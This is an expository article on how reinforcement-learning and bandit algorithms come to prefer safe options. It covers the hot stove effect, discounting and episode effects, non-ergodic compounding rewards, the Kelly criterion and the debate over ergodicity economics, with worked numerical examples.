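# Implicit risk aversion in learning systems: when summing rewards favours safe policies

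## Risk, return and the two sources of risk preference

Implicit risk aversion is the tendency of a learning system to favour predictable options over unpredictable ones of equal average value without being told to avoid risk. Much of the theory comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error from numerical rewards.

A system repeatedly chooses between two levers. The safe lever always pays 0, and the risky lever pays +1 or −1 with equal chance. Both pay 0 on average, so a system that maximises expected reward should be indifferent between them. Epsilon-greedy, a widely used algorithm, usually picks the option with the best average reward so far and otherwise picks at random. Its rules don't refer to how much the rewards vary. Haupt and Narayanan (2022) use this example in *Risk Preferences of Learning Algorithms* and prove that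 epsilon-greedy still comes to choose the safe lever with a probability that approaches one.

### Rewards and returns

A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each situation. After each action the system receives a numerical reward, and the return is the sum of the rewards over an episode or some stated period. Often each reward is discounted by a factor γ between 0 and 1 for every further step into the future, so that the return is r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ and so on, in the notation of *Natural and engineered safe reinforcement learning* (Mahajan and Seymour, 2026). The expected-sum criterion ranks policies by their expected return. *Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (Shen, Tobia and colleagues, 2014) calls choosing the option with the highest expected reward a risk-neutral rule, because it treats two options with the same expectation as equal whatever their spread.

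Over 100 undiscounted pulls, the expected sum of rewards is 0 whether a policy always pulls the safe lever, always pulls the risky one, or switches in response to results, because each pull adds 0 on average whatever came before. The realised total is the sum a policy actually collects. If the policy always pulls the risky lever, this total has a standard deviation of 10, so +10 or −10 is not unusual. The long-run return is the average reward per step as the number of steps grows without limit, including steps after any restart. Here it is 0 for both levers.

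Preferring the safe lever therefore does not lower expected reward, so the usual guarantee for such algorithms does not rule it out. A "no-regret" algorithm, in Haupt and Narayanan's sense, chooses inferior options with a probability that shrinks to zero, and neither lever is inferior.

The lever problem is a bandit problem, in which a system repeatedly chooses among options with unknown reward distributions and observes only the reward of the option it chose. Its choices do not affect the rewards the levers give later. Under full feedback, by contrast, the system also observes the reward the other lever would have given.

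### What counts as risk-averse

Economists describe risk aversion in two ways. The first uses a utility function, which assigns a value to each amount of money or reward. A risk-averse person has a concave utility function, in which each further unit adds no more value than the one before. Suppose that losses count double for this person, so that +1 has utility 1, 0 has utility 0 and −1 has utility −2. The risky lever then has an expected utility of −½, so the person would choose the safe lever.

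The other way compares the distributions directly. Starting from a sure payment of 0, moving a quarter of the probability to −1 and a quarter to +1 leaves the average at 0. Moving the remaining half in the same way produces the risky lever. Rothschild and Stiglitz (1970), in *Increasing Risk*, call each such step a mean-preserving spread. They proved that, when distributions A and B have the same mean, B can be obtained from A by a series of such spreads (or as the limit of a series) exactly when nobody with a concave utility function prefers B to A. Both conditions are also equivalent to B being the same as A with added noise that averages zero. This ordering is now called second-order stochastic dominance. With equal means, "A dominates B" means in effect that A is less spread out than B.

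Variance is a cruder measure and can give a different answer. Suppose one gamble loses 9 with probability one tenth and otherwise wins 1, while another wins or loses 4 with equal chance. Both average 0, and their variances are 9 and 16. A person who minds only losses greater than 5 will choose the gamble with the larger variance, because it never loses that much. Someone for whom winnings above 1 are worthless will choose the other. Neither gamble dominates, and Rothschild and Stiglitz stress that their ordering is only partial because risk-averse people disagree about how to rank some pairs. The two levers avoid this difficulty because a sure payment dominates every gamble with the same mean.

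### Where the preference comes from

An objective-level risk preference is part of the criterion that the system maximises. Most bandit algorithms are designed to maximise expected reward. *Risk-Aversion in Multi-armed Bandits* (2013) replaces that objective with a trade-off between reward and risk, using variance to measure risk. A common form of the trade-off, which Mahajan and Seymour also give, is expected return minus λ times a measure of risk. With variance as that measure, one pull of the risky lever scores −λ and one pull of the safe lever scores 0, so any positive λ favours the safe lever.

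Such a criterion does not add up from pull to pull. *Decision Variance in Risk-Averse Online Learning* (Vakili, Boukouvalas and Zhao, 2018) points out that a learner's uncertain choices add variance of their own, which the criterion also penalises. In the worst case, the learner's shortfall against the best option must grow in proportion to the number of rounds T, whereas the corresponding lower bound grows with the square root of T when only expected reward matters.

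A learning-induced risk preference comes from how the system samples, estimates or updates, not from the criterion. Under epsilon-greedy, for example, if the first pull of the risky lever pays −1, its average stands at −1, so the system switches to the safe lever and can correct the estimate only when it picks the risky lever at random. If the first pull pays +1, the system keeps pulling the risky lever, and further pulls bring the average down towards 0. Denrell's *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* describes the general pattern, known as the hot stove effect: learners that avoid options that look bad correct their overestimates but not their underestimates.

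Risk aversion can arise without a utility function. Oyarzun and Sarin (2011), in *Learning and Risk Aversion*, observe that expected utility theory does not cover people who neither know the payoff distributions nor hold beliefs about them. They study rules that use the latest payoff directly to update the probability of choosing each option. Under some of these rules, the probability of choosing the safest option rises on average in every environment. Under further conditions, these rules eventually choose as a risk-averse expected utility maximiser would if it knew the distributions.

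Uneven updating can produce the same preference without any gap in the feedback. Niv, Edlund and colleagues (2012), in *Neural Prediction Errors Reveal a Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement-Learning Process in the Human Brain*, asked people to choose between a sure 20 cents and an equal chance of 0 or 40 cents, without telling them the payoffs, and compared models of how they learned. In each model, the learner estimates an option's value, V, and adjusts it by a fraction of the prediction error, the reward minus V. In the "risk-sensitive" model, the fraction differs between good surprises (a₊) and bad ones (a₋). For the risky lever, the upward and downward updates balance when a₊(1 − V) = a₋(1 + V). If bad surprises count twice as much, V settles around −⅓, so the learner values the lever below a sure 0 even though it pays 0 on average.

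Shen and colleagues showed that applying a utility function to the prediction error amounts to maximising a risk-sensitive objective, and that the model of Niv and colleagues is a special case. Shen and colleagues' formula also values the risky lever at −⅓ when shortfalls count double. So whether the preference counts as objective-level or learning-induced depends on the task the designer set. It is learning-induced if the designer wanted an estimate of average reward, because the uneven steps distort that estimate. If the designer chose those steps to penalise shortfalls, they implement the objective and the preference is objective-level.

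People often confuse both sources with a form of caution that requires no risk preference. Suppose an episode has up to ten rounds. A safe action gives a reward of 1, while a gamble gives 2 or 0 with equal chance, and a 0 also ends the episode. Both actions have the same expected reward in the current round. Over the episode, a policy that always plays safe collects 10, while one that always gambles collects just under 2 on average because its episodes usually end early. A risk-neutral criterion therefore ranks the safe action well above the gamble, which endangers later rewards. In the last round there are no later rewards to lose, so the criterion ranks the two actions equally. It also ranks them equally in every round if a new episode begins immediately after each failure and the measure is long-run return, because each step then yields 1 on average under either policy. Mahajan and Seymour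 describe the extreme case, noting that some mistakes, such as severe injury or death, end learning itself.

### Three tests

To find out why a system favours the safe option, an experimenter can supply the reward distributions, show the rewards of the options not chosen, or let the system gather more data. The table gives the expected results for each source of the preference.

| Source of the preference | Distributions known | Full feedback | More data |
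|---|---|---|---|
| Risk term in the objective | Stays | Stays | Stays |
| Danger to later rewards | Stays | Stays | Stays |
| Selective sampling (hot stove effect) | Disappears | Disappears | Stays at equal means; fades if the risky option is better |
| Larger steps after bad surprises | Disappears | Stays | Stays if the step sizes are fixed |

One test is whether the preference survives when the system knows the distributions. If it can calculate from the true odds and still pulls the safe lever, ignorance cannot be the explanation. The remaining explanations are the objective and the danger to later rewards, which the experimenter can separate by removing the danger, for instance by letting the episode continue after a failed gamble. But many learners cannot take in a distribution. Epsilon-greedy works only from averages of its own experience, and the rules of Oyarzun and Sarin cannot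 use stated odds. For such systems, the test is to calculate what the criterion would favour if the odds were given. The test is also harder to interpret in people. Niv and colleagues note that choices from experience may rest on processes partly distinct from those that explicit information invokes, so telling people the odds may change how they choose as well as what they know.

Epsilon-greedy's risk preference should disappear under full feedback, because every estimate now receives its correction, and across many runs the average of the risky lever lies above 0 as often as below. A preference that vanishes under full feedback came from missing information about unchosen options. A preference that survives may belong to the objective, and Vakili and colleagues study their mean-variance criterion under both kinds of feedback. But it may also come from uneven updating, because the equation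 for V above holds whether the system chose the lever or only observed it. This test alone is therefore not enough to infer an objective-level preference. A single run is also weak evidence, since a running average can stay on one side of zero for a very long time by chance.

Risk aversion that comes from learning errors does not always fade as data accumulate. When the two options have equal means, epsilon-greedy's preference for the safe one grows stronger with time. Fading is a better test of whether risk aversion comes from learning errors or from a preference when the risky option has a slightly higher mean. In one simulation, Haupt and Narayanan compared a sure 0 with a risky option whose payoff was uniformly distributed between −1 and 1.2, with an average of 0.1. Epsilon-greedy avoided the better option for a long time, but its guarantee of finding the best option implies that this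 avoidance must eventually end. A system that maximises mean minus λ times variance would always avoid the risky option if λ were above about 0.25, because the variance is roughly 0.4 and the penalty would outweigh the gain. Even so, a short experiment cannot distinguish a slow fade from a permanent preference, and the effect of uneven updating with fixed step sizes does not fade at all.

### A definition for algorithms

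Because the same choices can have different causes, a definition that doesn't assume a particular cause is useful. Haupt and Narayanan (2026) give one for bandit problems in *Algorithmic Risk Aversion and Recommendation-Mediated Demand*. Here, P(aₜ = a) denotes the probability that the algorithm chooses option a in round t.

- The algorithm is risk-neutral if, for any two options a and b with equal means, P(aₜ = a) and P(aₜ = b) have the same limit as t grows.
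- It is risk-averse if, whenever a and b have equal means and a dominates b in the second-order sense, the limit of P(aₜ = a) is strictly greater than the limit of P(aₜ = b).
- It is perfectly risk-averse if, whenever one option beats every other, either by a higher mean or by dominance, the probability of choosing that option tends to one.

The definition concerns behaviour in the limit, so an algorithm could avoid risk for a million rounds and still qualify as risk-neutral. Oyarzun and Sarin instead define risk aversion over a single step. They call a learning rule "monotonically risk averse" if the probability of choosing one of the safest options never falls, on average, from one period to the next. Their definition suits decisions that a person makes only a few times, such as choosing a school.

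Risk neutrality in the sense of Haupt and Narayanan is also rather demanding. An algorithm that settled every tie in alphabetical order would fail the requirement of equal limits, even though spread would play no part in its choices. An algorithm that successfully maximises a mean-variance criterion and one that merely stops sampling disappointing levers can both end up choosing the safe lever almost every time. The definition covers only what an algorithm does in the limit, so the term "risk-averse" here implies nothing about a motive or the objective its designer chose.

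## What an expected sum of rewards prefers

The expected value of a sum equals the sum of the expected values, even when the rewards depend on one another. Over T steps, a policy's expected return is therefore

E[r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T] = E[r₁] + E[r₂] + … + E[r_T],

and the criterion is risk-neutral about this total however large the stakes. A policy that always collects 100 loses to one that collects 101 million in one run out of a million and nothing in the others, since the second has an expected total of 101.

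In expected utility terms, such a system has the utility function u(G) = G, where G is the return. An extra point adds the same utility whether the system has collected 5 points or 5,000.

Choosing different rewards does not usually help. Most reinforcement learning uses Markovian rewards, which depend only on the current state, the action and perhaps the next state. Suppose a designer wants the system to maximise the expected square root of its total, a concave and hence risk-averse objective. The first point collected should then add 1 to the score and the second only 0.41, because √2 is about 1.41. A Markovian reward has to be the same both times unless the state records what the system has already collected. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) proves more generally that the only increasing transformations of the return such rewards can express are affine. These multiply the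 return by a positive constant and add another constant, which leaves the attitude to risk unchanged. If the state includes the running total, the designer can set each step's reward to the change in the total's square root, and these rewards add up to the square root of the final total.

A risk-neutral criterion can still favour policies that look overly cautious or reckless. This may be due to the environment, the period over which rewards are summed, or how one reward affects the next.

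### Irreversible loss

Thoppe, Prashanth and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Exponential Utility*, give an example with two states. In the ordinary state, a safe action pays 0 and changes nothing, while a risky action pays 1 but has a 1% chance of sending the system to a bad state, which costs 10 per step for ever. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, the risky action has an expected return of 0.917 and the safe action 0.826, so the expected-sum criterion favours the gamble. (The safe figure is above 0 because it assumes that the system plays safe once and gambles from the next step on, and 0.9 × 0.917 is 0.826.)

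At a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the expected sum of rewards favours constant gambling, even though a system that keeps gambling ends up in the bad state after 100 steps on average. Each gamble gains 1 now and brings a 1% chance of losing 10 on every later step. The discounted weights of those later steps add up to γ + γ² + γ³ + … = γ/(1 − γ), so the expected loss is 0.1 × γ/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.9 this is 0.9, slightly less than the gain of 1. Gain and loss are equal at γ = 10/11, or about 0.909, and above that the same risk-neutral criterion favours the safe action. Thoppe and colleagues solve the example only for γ = 0.9. Solving their equations for other discount factors gives constant gambling a value of about −15 at γ = 0.95 and about −447 at γ = 0.99, against 0 for always playing safe.

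Thoppe and colleagues calculate that under exponential utility, a criterion that does penalise risk, the gamble's value at γ = 0.9 falls to −47.59, so the safe action has the higher value. Someone who sees only that a system plays safe therefore cannot tell whether its criterion is risk-averse or just gives more weight to the future.

Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning*, describe a delivery robot with a similar choice. It earns 100 points per delivery and loses 1 per time step. The direct route takes 10 steps but leads through a crowd, where each trip carries a 1% chance that somebody destroys the robot for good. The safe route takes 20 steps. The direct route earns about 89 points per trip on average and the safe one 80, but a robot that always takes the direct route will almost surely be destroyed eventually.

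The example shows a problem with judging routes by a single trip, not with using expected sums. A robot that always takes the direct route has an expected lifetime total of 8,910 points (89.1 divided by the 1% hazard), while the safe robot's total grows by 80 with every trip, without limit. If both robots attempt the same number of trips, the safe route has the higher expected total from the 23rd trip on. If they are compared over the same amount of time, the direct route stays ahead for longer, because the robot can make two direct trips in the time one safe trip takes, but it falls behind after about 1,900 steps. A risk-neutral owner who expects the robot to work longer than that should therefore choose the safe route.

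### Episode totals and restarts

Many systems learn in episodes, and it is natural to score a policy by its total reward per episode. In an invented example, policy A earns 1 per step and has a 1% chance of ending the episode after each step, so its episodes last 100 steps on average and its expected total is 100. Policy B earns 3 per step but has a 5% chance of ending the episode after each step. Its episodes last 20 steps on average and its expected total is 60, so A ranks higher.

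If a new episode begins immediately and without penalty, choosing A is wrong for anyone who cares about the long-run return, because B earns 3 per step indefinitely and A earns only 1. The episode total treats the end of an episode as the loss of all later reward, even though the system starts earning again at once.

Restarts that take time or lose points can make A the better policy. If each restart takes c steps in which the system earns nothing, the long-run return per step is 100/(100 + c) for A and 60/(20 + c) for B, so A is better once c exceeds 100. If a restart instead takes no time but loses a fixed number of points, A is better when that loss exceeds 50. At either threshold, both policies earn half a point per step. A is also better when the system gets a fixed number of episodes, even just one, however long they last. The episode total is therefore a good criterion when the scarce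 resource is episodes rather than time.

A's episodes vary a great deal in length, and its episode total has a standard deviation of about 99, compared with about 58 for B. A small spread therefore doesn't explain the preference for A either, though someone who watches A stay out of trouble may call it the cautious policy.

The ranking also depends on where the designer puts the zero of the reward scale. Subtracting the same amount from every reward leaves B's long-run lead over A at 2 points per step, but it lowers A's expected episode total by 100 times that amount and B's by only 20 times. Subtracting half a point per step makes both totals 50, and subtracting more puts B ahead. With 2 points subtracted, A's expected total is −100 and B's is +20. Other things being equal, an expected sum favours longer episodes when rewards are positive and shorter ones when they are negative.

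This effect occurs in adversarial imitation learning, in which a system learns to copy an expert from recorded demonstrations. A classifier, called the discriminator, estimates the probability D that an action came from the expert, and the system gets a higher reward for actions that look like the expert's. The two common reward formulas are −log(1 − D), which is positive at every step, and log D, which is negative at every step. Positive rewards give the system no reason to finish a task quickly, while negative rewards tend to make it end the episode before it has learned to stay in good states. *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (2021) calls these problems survival bias and penalty bias.

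Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, work through a small case. An expert goes from a first state to a second and from there to the goal. A rival policy goes from the first state to the second, returns to the first, and then follows the expert's route. The trained discriminator gives the expert's two steps rewards of about 0.3 and 0.477, and the step back a reward close to zero. With a discount factor of 0.99, the expert's route is worth about 0.77 and the detour about 1.06. The system therefore gets more reward by looping than by copying the expert, even though the discriminator correctly classifies the step back as one the expert never takes.

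They also tested how well a robot could perform from the sign of the reward alone, without learning anything from the expert. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that must hop without falling, they fixed the discriminator's output at 0.5 for every action, so the robot earned the same positive reward for each step it stayed in the episode. It still scored around 1,000, about a third of the expert's score, and did better than a system trained to copy the expert's actions directly. The same kind of positive reward failed completely on tasks in which a simulated robot arm had to reach or push a block as fast as possible, even with 600 expert demonstrations.

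The remedy is less clear. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) recommends rewards that can be positive or negative, arguing that these favour neither survival nor termination. But Kostrikov and colleagues had already found that with one such reward the system often learns to end the episode instead of improving, because early in training the discriminator can easily tell the system from the expert and most rewards are therefore negative. Their solution keeps the reward formula and changes the value of stopping. Most implementations assign zero reward after an episode ends, whereas theirs learns a reward for the final state from the demonstrations. With this correction the system quickly learned the robot-arm tasks. The approach addresses the source of the bias, since whether a reward is positive or negative matters only in comparison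 with what the system gets for stopping.

### Short windows and discounting

Measuring rewards over a short period can produce apparent caution even when nothing is uncertain. Suppose a familiar policy yields a reward of 1 per step from the start, while another yields nothing for 20 steps, perhaps because the system is building something, and 2 per step afterwards. After n steps, for n above 20, the totals are n and 2(n − 20), so the familiar policy leads until the totals become equal at step 40. Somebody who compares them at step 30 sees totals of 30 and 20 and keeps the familiar policy.

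Discounting has a similar effect without a fixed cut-off. The steady policy is worth 1/(1 − γ) and the slow starter 2γ²⁰/(1 − γ), so the slow starter is worth more only if γ²⁰ is greater than one half, which requires a discount factor above about 0.966. Even with exact predictions of every future reward, a system can therefore prefer the policy that earns less in the long run, whereas the previous section's epsilon-greedy learner avoided a better option because it had learned incorrectly from its experience.

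The average-reward criterion, which ranks policies by their expected long-run return, does not use a window. It gives the slow starter 2 and the steady policy 1. However, rewards in any finite stretch of time have no effect on the ranking, so the criterion would favour the slow starter even if the first million steps gave no reward.

Short windows can also make a system reckless when the costs come late. In Thoppe and colleagues' example, suppose the episode ends after a known number of steps and there is no discounting. A gamble still gains 1 at once, but it brings an expected loss of 0.1 for every step that remains after it. Working backwards from the end shows that the best policy plays safe until ten steps are left and gambles from then on. The criterion and the odds stay the same throughout, but less of a gamble's damage falls inside the window as the end approaches.

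A designer can choose a discount factor by treating it as the probability that an episode continues after each step. An episode that continues with probability 0.9, with undiscounted rewards, has the same expected total as an endless episode with γ = 0.9, but the spread differs. If every step gives a reward of 1, the discounted sum is exactly 10, while the total in the episode with random ending averages 10 and has a standard deviation of about 9.5. This difference doesn't matter under a risk-neutral criterion, but Su, Hau and colleagues, in *Risk-averse Total-reward Reinforcement Learning*, stress that the discounted and total-reward objectives are no longer equivalent once the criterion is risk-averse. A designer who adds a risk penalty therefore has to decide whether γ reflects a preference for earlier rewards or a real chance that the process will stop.

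### Compounding rewards

In the cases so far, maximising the expected sum over a longer horizon leads to choices most people would consider sensible, but this changes when gains and losses compound. *Reinforcement learning with non-ergodic reward increments* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2023) uses a coin game from the physicist Ole Peters. A player starts with 100, and each flip increases their wealth by 50% on heads or reduces it by 40% on tails. The reward in each round is the change in wealth, so the sum of the rewards is the total gain.

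Expected wealth grows by 5% a round, because the average of 1.5 and 0.6 is 1.05. But one head and one tail multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so over a run with equal numbers of heads and tails, wealth shrinks by about 5% a round (the square root of 0.9 is roughly 0.949). Starting from 100, the four equally likely results after two rounds are 225, 90, 90 and 36. Their mean is 110.25, but only one is above 100.

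The gap grows quickly. After 1,000 rounds, the player needs at least 558 heads to come out ahead, which happens in about one run out of 7,000. Expected wealth is then about 10²³, but nearly all of it comes from runs with around 714 heads, which are too rare to appear in any feasible simulation. When Baumann and colleagues simulated ten players for 1,000 rounds, all ten ended with almost nothing.

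If the player can choose what fraction F of wealth to stake in each round, expected wealth after T rounds is 100 × (1 + 0.05F)^T. This is largest at F = 1, so a player who maximises the expected sum stakes everything every round. The advantage over smaller stakes grows with T.

#### Non-ergodic rewards

The coin game's rewards are non-ergodic. In their 2026 tutorial, Baumann and colleagues define rewards as ergodic if, under a fixed policy, the average across infinitely many parallel runs at any one step equals the average along one endless run. The two levers of the previous section have ergodic rewards because each lever's average reward is 0 by either measure. In the coin game, when the player stakes everything, the average across runs grows without limit, while the average along almost every single run goes to zero.

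A theorem in the tutorial correctly classifies a random sequence of +1 and −1 as ergodic. In the earlier paper, Baumann and colleagues treat such a sequence as non-ergodic because the variance of its total keeps growing. But their definition concerns the total divided by the number of steps, and the variance of that quantity shrinks to zero. Additive noise alone is therefore not enough to make the two averages differ.

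According to the tutorial, the averages can also differ when rewards depend on earlier rewards, when the environment keeps changing, or when the system starts in one of several separate worlds. A delivery robot might start in a small town or a big city, for instance, and the policy with the best average over both might be the best in neither. The tutorial also lists irreversible loss, but for the robot that takes the direct route, the difference is temporary. The chance that the robot still exists falls towards zero, so its expected reward per step eventually falls to zero too, as the reward per step does along a single run. This is why the safe route has the higher expected total after enough trips, whereas in the coin game a smaller stake never does.

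Switching to the average-reward criterion does not solve the problem, as both papers point out. That criterion takes the expectation across runs before letting time go to infinity, so staking everything would still be the best policy in the coin game.

#### The logarithmic transformation

The usual solution is to reward changes in the logarithm of wealth instead of changes in wealth. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so each round adds log(1 + 0.5F) or log(1 − 0.4F), whatever the player owns at the time. These amounts have the same distribution in every round, and their average along one long run equals their expected value,

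½ log(1 + 0.5F) + ½ log(1 − 0.4F) = ½ log(1 + 0.1F − 0.2F²).

The expression is largest at F = 0.25, where a typical run grows by about 0.6% a round. This is the stake given by the Kelly criterion, a 1956 rule for sizing bets. At F = 0.5 a typical run doesn't grow, and any larger stake shrinks wealth in the long run. A player who stakes a quarter has expected wealth that grows by 1.25% a round instead of 5%, but almost surely ends up richer after enough rounds than one who stakes everything.

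Baumann and colleagues tested whether this problem affects proximal policy optimisation (PPO), one of the most widely used reinforcement-learning algorithms. They trained PPO on 100,000 episodes of the game, letting it choose the stake, and then ran the resulting policy 100 times for 1,000 rounds, each time with a starting wealth of 100. They repeated the experiment with rewards based on the logarithm, and again with a transformation that their method had estimated from a recorded run without using the rules of the game.

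| Reward in training | Median final wealth | Mean final wealth |
|---|---|---|
| Change in wealth | 0.00025 | 115 |
| Change in the logarithm of wealth | 5,645 | 15,883 |
| Change in the estimated transformation | 17,517 | 956,884 |

The first policy lost nearly everything in the typical run, but it was still less extreme than the theoretical optimum of staking 100%. Its median of 0.00025 corresponds to a constant stake of about 69%. PPO estimates expectations from the episodes it has seen, and the runs that give the full stake the highest expected value almost never occur.

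The policy trained on expected wealth also had the lowest mean, but this was a result of the small test. When Baumann and colleagues ran that policy a million times, its mean rose to about 48,000, above the 15,883 of the logarithmic policy's 100 runs. The means of such lopsided distributions depend heavily on the number of runs, so the medians are better evidence. The medians could still be higher, since a constant stake of 25% would have a median of about 50,000. Baumann and colleagues add that the numbers vary between training runs and that the transformed versions sometimes get stuck at a stake of zero.

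More risk aversion is not always better. The system always learned to stake nothing when trained with the risk-averse form of an exponential transformation that is common in risk-sensitive reinforcement learning. It kept its 100 and missed the growth that a moderate stake would have brought.

#### From the coin game to other tasks

Outside such games the right transformation is usually unknown. Baumann and colleagues estimate one from how the size of the reward varies with the total collected so far, then rescale the total so that its changes have roughly constant variance. They built this into REINFORCE, a simple algorithm that updates its policy after each complete episode, and tested it on two standard simulated tasks. In the cart-pole task, where a moving cart has to balance a pole, they doubled the pole's length after training, and the modified algorithm did slightly better than the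 original. In the reacher task, where a two-part arm has to follow a target, they lengthened one part of the arm by half after training, and only the modified algorithm still worked. These comparisons rest on five runs per algorithm. They also measure how well a policy works on a changed machine, rather than how it chooses between gambles with known odds.

Sheng and Baumann (2025), in *Beyond expected value*, avoid estimating a transformation. Their objective is

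(1 − λ) × expected discounted return + λ × long-run growth rate,

where λ lies between 0 and 1. When rewards compound, the geometric mean of the growth factors gives the growth rate, just as the square root of 0.9 does in the coin game. In other tasks the rewards may be negative, so Sheng and Baumann use a substitute. They add up the rewards in a sliding window of N steps, take the N-th root of the size of the sum, and put the sign back.

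They compared the method with ordinary multi-step Q-learning, which is the case λ = 0, over 100 test episodes per setting. Every non-zero λ they tried did better than the baseline in Lunar Lander, a simulated landing task, with N = 2, and most did better in cart-pole, with N = 5. Both the median and mean return rose. In their tutorial, Baumann and colleagues report that the method with λ = 1 also learns a winning strategy in the coin game.

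It is less certain that the method makes a system more careful in general. With N = 2 the substitute is a signed square root, which favours certainty for gains but gambling for losses. A certain window total of 8 scores 2.83, while an equal chance of 0 or 16 scores 2 on average. A certain −8 scores −2.83, while an equal chance of 0 or −16 scores −2 on average. A task like Lunar Lander has both gains and losses, so better returns there do not show which effect was responsible.

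The tutorial describes a third method, which leaves the rewards unchanged but has the system face the same choice many times within one training episode, with its wealth carried over between rounds. In a version of the coin game where the 40% loss has probability p and the alternative leaves wealth unchanged, the gamble increases expected wealth when p is below about 56%, but gives a positive growth rate only when p is below about 44%. A fair coin falls between these thresholds. In experiments of this type, systems trained on single rounds switched to the safe option near the expected-wealth threshold, while training on repeated rounds moved the switch to the growth-rate threshold. According to the tutorial, researchers have applied all three methods only to fairly simple tasks, and nobody yet has a good measure of how non-ergodic a typical task is. It is also unclear how discounting fits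 into the theory.

### Is the growth rate just another utility function?

An expected utility maximiser with logarithmic utility would maximise the expected logarithm of wealth. Economists have therefore asked what the theory of non-ergodic rewards, which its supporters call ergodicity economics, adds to their own theory. *'Ergodicity Economics' is Pseudoscience* (2023) interprets it as advice, already contained in the Kelly criterion, to maximise an investment's geometric growth rate. Ford and Kay (2023), in *The Limitations of Growth-Optimal Approaches to Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, call it traditional growth optimisation with a new metaphysical justification.

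Its supporters accept the mathematical overlap. *Menger 1934 revisited* (2011) calls logarithmic utility mathematically equivalent to the solution based on averages over time, but conceptually quite different. Economists use the curve to describe how much a person values money, whereas the time-average account derives it from the way wealth grows, without any psychology. The two accounts make different predictions when the environment changes. *Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans* (Meder, Rabe and colleagues, 2019) states that linear utility is optimal if gains and losses add up. A player who maximises the growth rate of wealth should thus become risk-neutral when the coin game pays fixed amounts instead of percentages, while a player with a fixed taste for logarithmic utility should remain risk-averse.

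*The time interpretation of expected utility theory* (2018) goes further and claims that people who maximise expected utility are guaranteed to lose utility over time unless their utility function matches the growth process. Taken literally, this is too strong. In the coin game, someone with the utility function −1/wealth, which is more risk-averse than the logarithm, would stake about 12% of their wealth each round. Their wealth grows by almost 0.5% a round in a typical run, and their utility rises with it. The claim holds only in the weaker sense that they will eventually have less than someone who stakes 25%.

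Doctor, Wakker and Wang (2020), in *Economists' views on the ergodicity problem*, object that expected utility never assumed ergodicity. It ranks probability distributions, including those of decisions made only once, and does not require anyone to experience the average. They also give a counterexample to choosing by growth rate. A person with $10,000 faces three rounds of one of two processes. The first divides wealth by 1,000 every round, which is certain to leave less than a cent. The second multiplies wealth by 10 with a probability of 99.99% and otherwise divides it by 10 to the power of 200,000. It leaves $10 million with a probability above 99.9%. The first process has the higher growth rate because the rare loss in the second is so large, but nearly everybody would choose the second.

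The example works because it has only three rounds. Over 100,000 rounds the disaster would almost certainly happen, and the growth rate would then be a good guide to the outcome. But the example still refutes the idea that one should always maximise the growth rate when wealth compounds. Over a short horizon, compounding alone is no reason to use the logarithm, and choosing it is a decision about how much risk to accept.

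In *Reply to "The Limitations of Growth-Optimal Approaches to Decision Making Under Uncertainty"*, Hulme, Vanhoyweghen and colleagues (2023) defend the theory against Ford and Kay, whom they read as claiming that it applies only where no measurable uncertainty is left. They reply that uncertainty remains large in the situations the theory covers, and that the theory has made different predictions from expected utility in laboratory experiments. This answers the charge that the theory has no content of its own, but it does not show that a designer must adopt the growth rate as the goal.

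Whether a designer should do so depends partly on who bears the losses. Suppose several players toss separate coins, stake everything, and share their wealth equally after every round. With two players, wealth still shrinks by about 0.2% a round in the long run. With three it grows by about 1.6%, and with more players the rate approaches the expected value's 5% growth. If they all depend on the same coin, sharing does not help. *Decision Theory and Stochastic Growth* (Robson, Samuelson and Steiner, 2023) treats this distinction formally and shows that maximising growth is equivalent to a utility-maximisation problem when each individual's risk is separate, and to choosing a growth-optimal portfolio when everyone shares the risk. The expected sum can therefore be the right criterion for a large fleet of trading programs with independent risks and a common account, even though following it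 would ruin almost any of them trading alone.

In the terms of the previous section, a system that maximises the expected logarithm of wealth has an objective-level risk preference, because the criterion itself penalises spread in wealth. This is true even if the designer chose the criterion for long-run growth rather than from a dislike of risk. The caution comes from taking the logarithm, since maximising the expected sum of untransformed rewards in the coin game leads to the largest possible stake.

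## Learners that track average rewards: proofs and simulations

In the coin game, a system avoided large stakes only after its designer changed its criterion. A learner that estimates average rewards from its own choices can become cautious without such a change. For simple learners, a short calculation gives the strength of the preference for safe options.

### The hot stove effect

In the two-lever example from the beginning, the safe lever always pays 0 and the risky one pays +1 or −1 with equal chance. A purely greedy learner, which never explores, tries the risky lever once and keeps pulling it as long as that lever's running total is not negative. When the total turns negative, so does the average, and the learner switches to the safe lever.

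Half of all runs lose on their first pull of the risky lever and leave it with an estimate of −1. Another eighth win once, then lose twice, and leave after the third pull with an average of −⅓. They never return, because the safe lever's payoffs don't change their estimate of the risky one. Runs that start with a win keep pulling the risky lever, but the more they pull, the more likely their total is to drop below zero at some point.

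The probability that the learner is still choosing the risky lever after 100 draws is C(100, 50)/2¹⁰⁰, or about 8%. After 10,000 draws it is 0.8%, and almost every run eventually settles on the safe lever. In those runs, the learner's final estimates of the risky lever's mean reward average about −0.57, although the true mean is 0.

None of this lowers the expected sum of rewards. After 100 rounds, 92% of the runs have lost exactly 1 point and the other 8% are ahead by about 11.6 points on average, so the mean return is about zero. A learner that picks its lever by tossing a coin has the same mean return, so you could not tell the two apart by that measure alone.

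Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, named the hot stove effect after Mark Twain's cat, which burns itself on a hot stove lid and afterwards avoids cold ones too. They show that repeating whatever has succeeded is enough to produce a bias against both risky and new options, in competitive selection as well as in learning. People usually explain a reluctance to take risks or to change by traits such as uncertainty avoidance.

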